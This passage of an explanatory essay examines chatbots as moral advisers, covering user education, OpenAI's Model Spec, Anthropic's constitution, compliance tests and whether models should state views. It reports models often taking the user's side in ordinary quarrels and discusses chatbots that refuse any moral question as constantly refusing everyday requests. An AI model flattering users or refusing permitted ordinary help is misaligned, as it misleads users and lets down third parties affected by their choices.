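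Questions also help only if the person has something useful to draw on. Someone who can't see why a lie would hurt their partner may answer ten questions and still not see it. A person who has to decide in five minutes may reasonably want to know what the adviser thinks.

### Could education help?

Krügel and colleagues propose training users in two kinds of literacy instead of relying only on changes to chatbots. Digital literacy means understanding roughly how a chatbot works, so that users don't mistake fluent text for moral authority. Ethical literacy means having a considered moral position of one's own. The researchers think many people lack such a position, which leaves them open to whatever advice they get. They expect people who develop one to become more critical of AI naturally.

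They are right to doubt that digital literacy is enough on its own, because people can know what a chatbot is without knowing whether a particular answer is good. People followed the algorithm that imitated convicted criminals even though they knew what it was, and labelling text as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive.

The case for ethical literacy is plausible but rests on little evidence. The trolley experiment didn't measure how firm people's moral views were or test whether teaching changes anything.

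Firm convictions could also make calibration worse, because a person who is certain and wrong will reject good advice as readily as bad. Krügel and colleagues note that utilitarians and followers of Kant tend to disagree about the bridge dilemma, so ethical education can't consist of learning the answer. People would gain more from practicing how to spot what an argument leaves out and how to judge similar cases alike. Even professional training may not be enough, since readers rated moral philosophers' answers no higher than the public's.

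It may also be hard to interest people in lessons. Participants in the trolley experiment tended to consider themselves more ethical than the other participants, and people who see themselves that way are unlikely to believe they need lessons.

Developers could instead train chatbots to decline moral questions. Krügel and colleagues object that a chatbot may not recognize a moral question, and that one that did would be "fairly useless" because so many everyday decisions have a moral side that it would refuse constantly. If the seller asks only which website pays most for used laptops, the chatbot has no information about the uncle. It couldn't help anyone sell anything if it first had to rule out every possible broken promise.

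### What developers tell their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

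The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages of the spec closest to moral advice. OpenAI warns against a model that seeks immediate approval and against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. In its example of an angry email, the model can point out that the sender might regret it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as the sender's decision. This is close to the questioning adviser, except that the model may raise a consideration of its own.

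An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes rules for contested questions. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar overall, though the details may have changed. Under the 2025 rules, a model gives a balanced answer by default. For example, if asked whether the wealthy should pay more tax, it sets out the case for and against. It should answer plainly where there is no moral ambiguity, as in OpenAI's example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It shouldn't avoid a subject just because it is controversial, since OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda".

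A company that builds on the model may override the balance, for example by having it argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know this. The 2025 rules also require the model to give the same facts in answer to an objective question, however someone phrases it. For subjective questions, the model may explain its interpretation and assumptions, and it shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. A chatbot could follow these rules and still fail the rewording check on a moral dilemma.

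Anthropic relies more on character than on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, the company compares the Claude it wants to a person who has good values and is very good at their job. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the company's hope that people "across ethical traditions" would recognize Claude as sensible and open-minded. Anthropic cares more about how Claude handles particular situations than about its skill at moral theory. It also wants Claude to show professional reticence on contested political and social questions, as a commentary in Lawfare notes.

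The same commentary calls the document's values strongly Western because they center on individual privacy, autonomy and well-being. Those values can affect Claude's advice even if it never volunteers an opinion on abortion, since an adviser who keeps quiet about politics can still treat a family quarrel as mainly a question of what the individual wants. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of lean in nearly all the models they tested.

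### Do the models comply?

OpenAI has tested how well its models follow its own rules, the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) reported that they followed it significantly better than the company's best system of May 2024, but still had significant room for improvement. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a larger effort to measure this with a set of tests.

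Such tests are useful, but a developer that writes both the rules and the test can miss the same problem in both. The tests also measure only the model's answers, not whether users give them the right weight. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases. The 2025 example about tall people has the same weakness.

Krügel and colleagues noted that ChatGPT eventually stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, but that is the most famous dilemma in the field and easy to recognize. On the more ordinary quarrels that Cheng and colleagues used, models often took the user's side. A model that is careful about textbook dilemmas may thus still give careless advice about a user's marriage, where the advice is more likely to matter.

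### Should a model give its own view?

A model that withholds its view leaves the decision to the user, but other people are often worse off as a result. If the seller is tempted by $100 and the chatbot can tell that the promise matters more, it lets the uncle down by giving only a neutral list of considerations. A model that never takes a position also can't criticize the user's conduct, and such criticism may be what prompted more people to apologize in the experiments on quarrels.

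A model that gives its view can help more, but any mistake in that view reaches an enormous number of people. The developer also gains influence over moral opinion without anyone having voted for it.

Giving balanced answers by default and plain ones in clear cases is a sensible compromise, but deciding which cases are clear is itself a moral judgment. Many people once thought slavery was open to debate, and a model trained on their writing might have given both sides.

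It would help if chatbots treated private quarrels differently from public controversies. On a question like abortion law, people can hear many arguments elsewhere, and they decide together, so a shared error does more damage. The seller deciding whether to keep a promise may have nobody else to ask, and the answer depends heavily on details that differ from case to case. The chatbot therefore has more reason to be frank about the promise than about the law, provided the seller has told it enough of the story.

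Some questions are both personal and political. A pregnant woman who asks whether it would be wrong to have an abortion is asking about her own life and about one of the most divisive questions in politics. She may feel abandoned if a chatbot only lists the positions people hold, but if it gives a verdict, she may give it more weight than any chatbot's opinion deserves. The chatbot could ask what she already thinks and which considerations trouble her, and then help her examine them. Developers need to decide in advance whether it should give its own opinion if she still asks for one.
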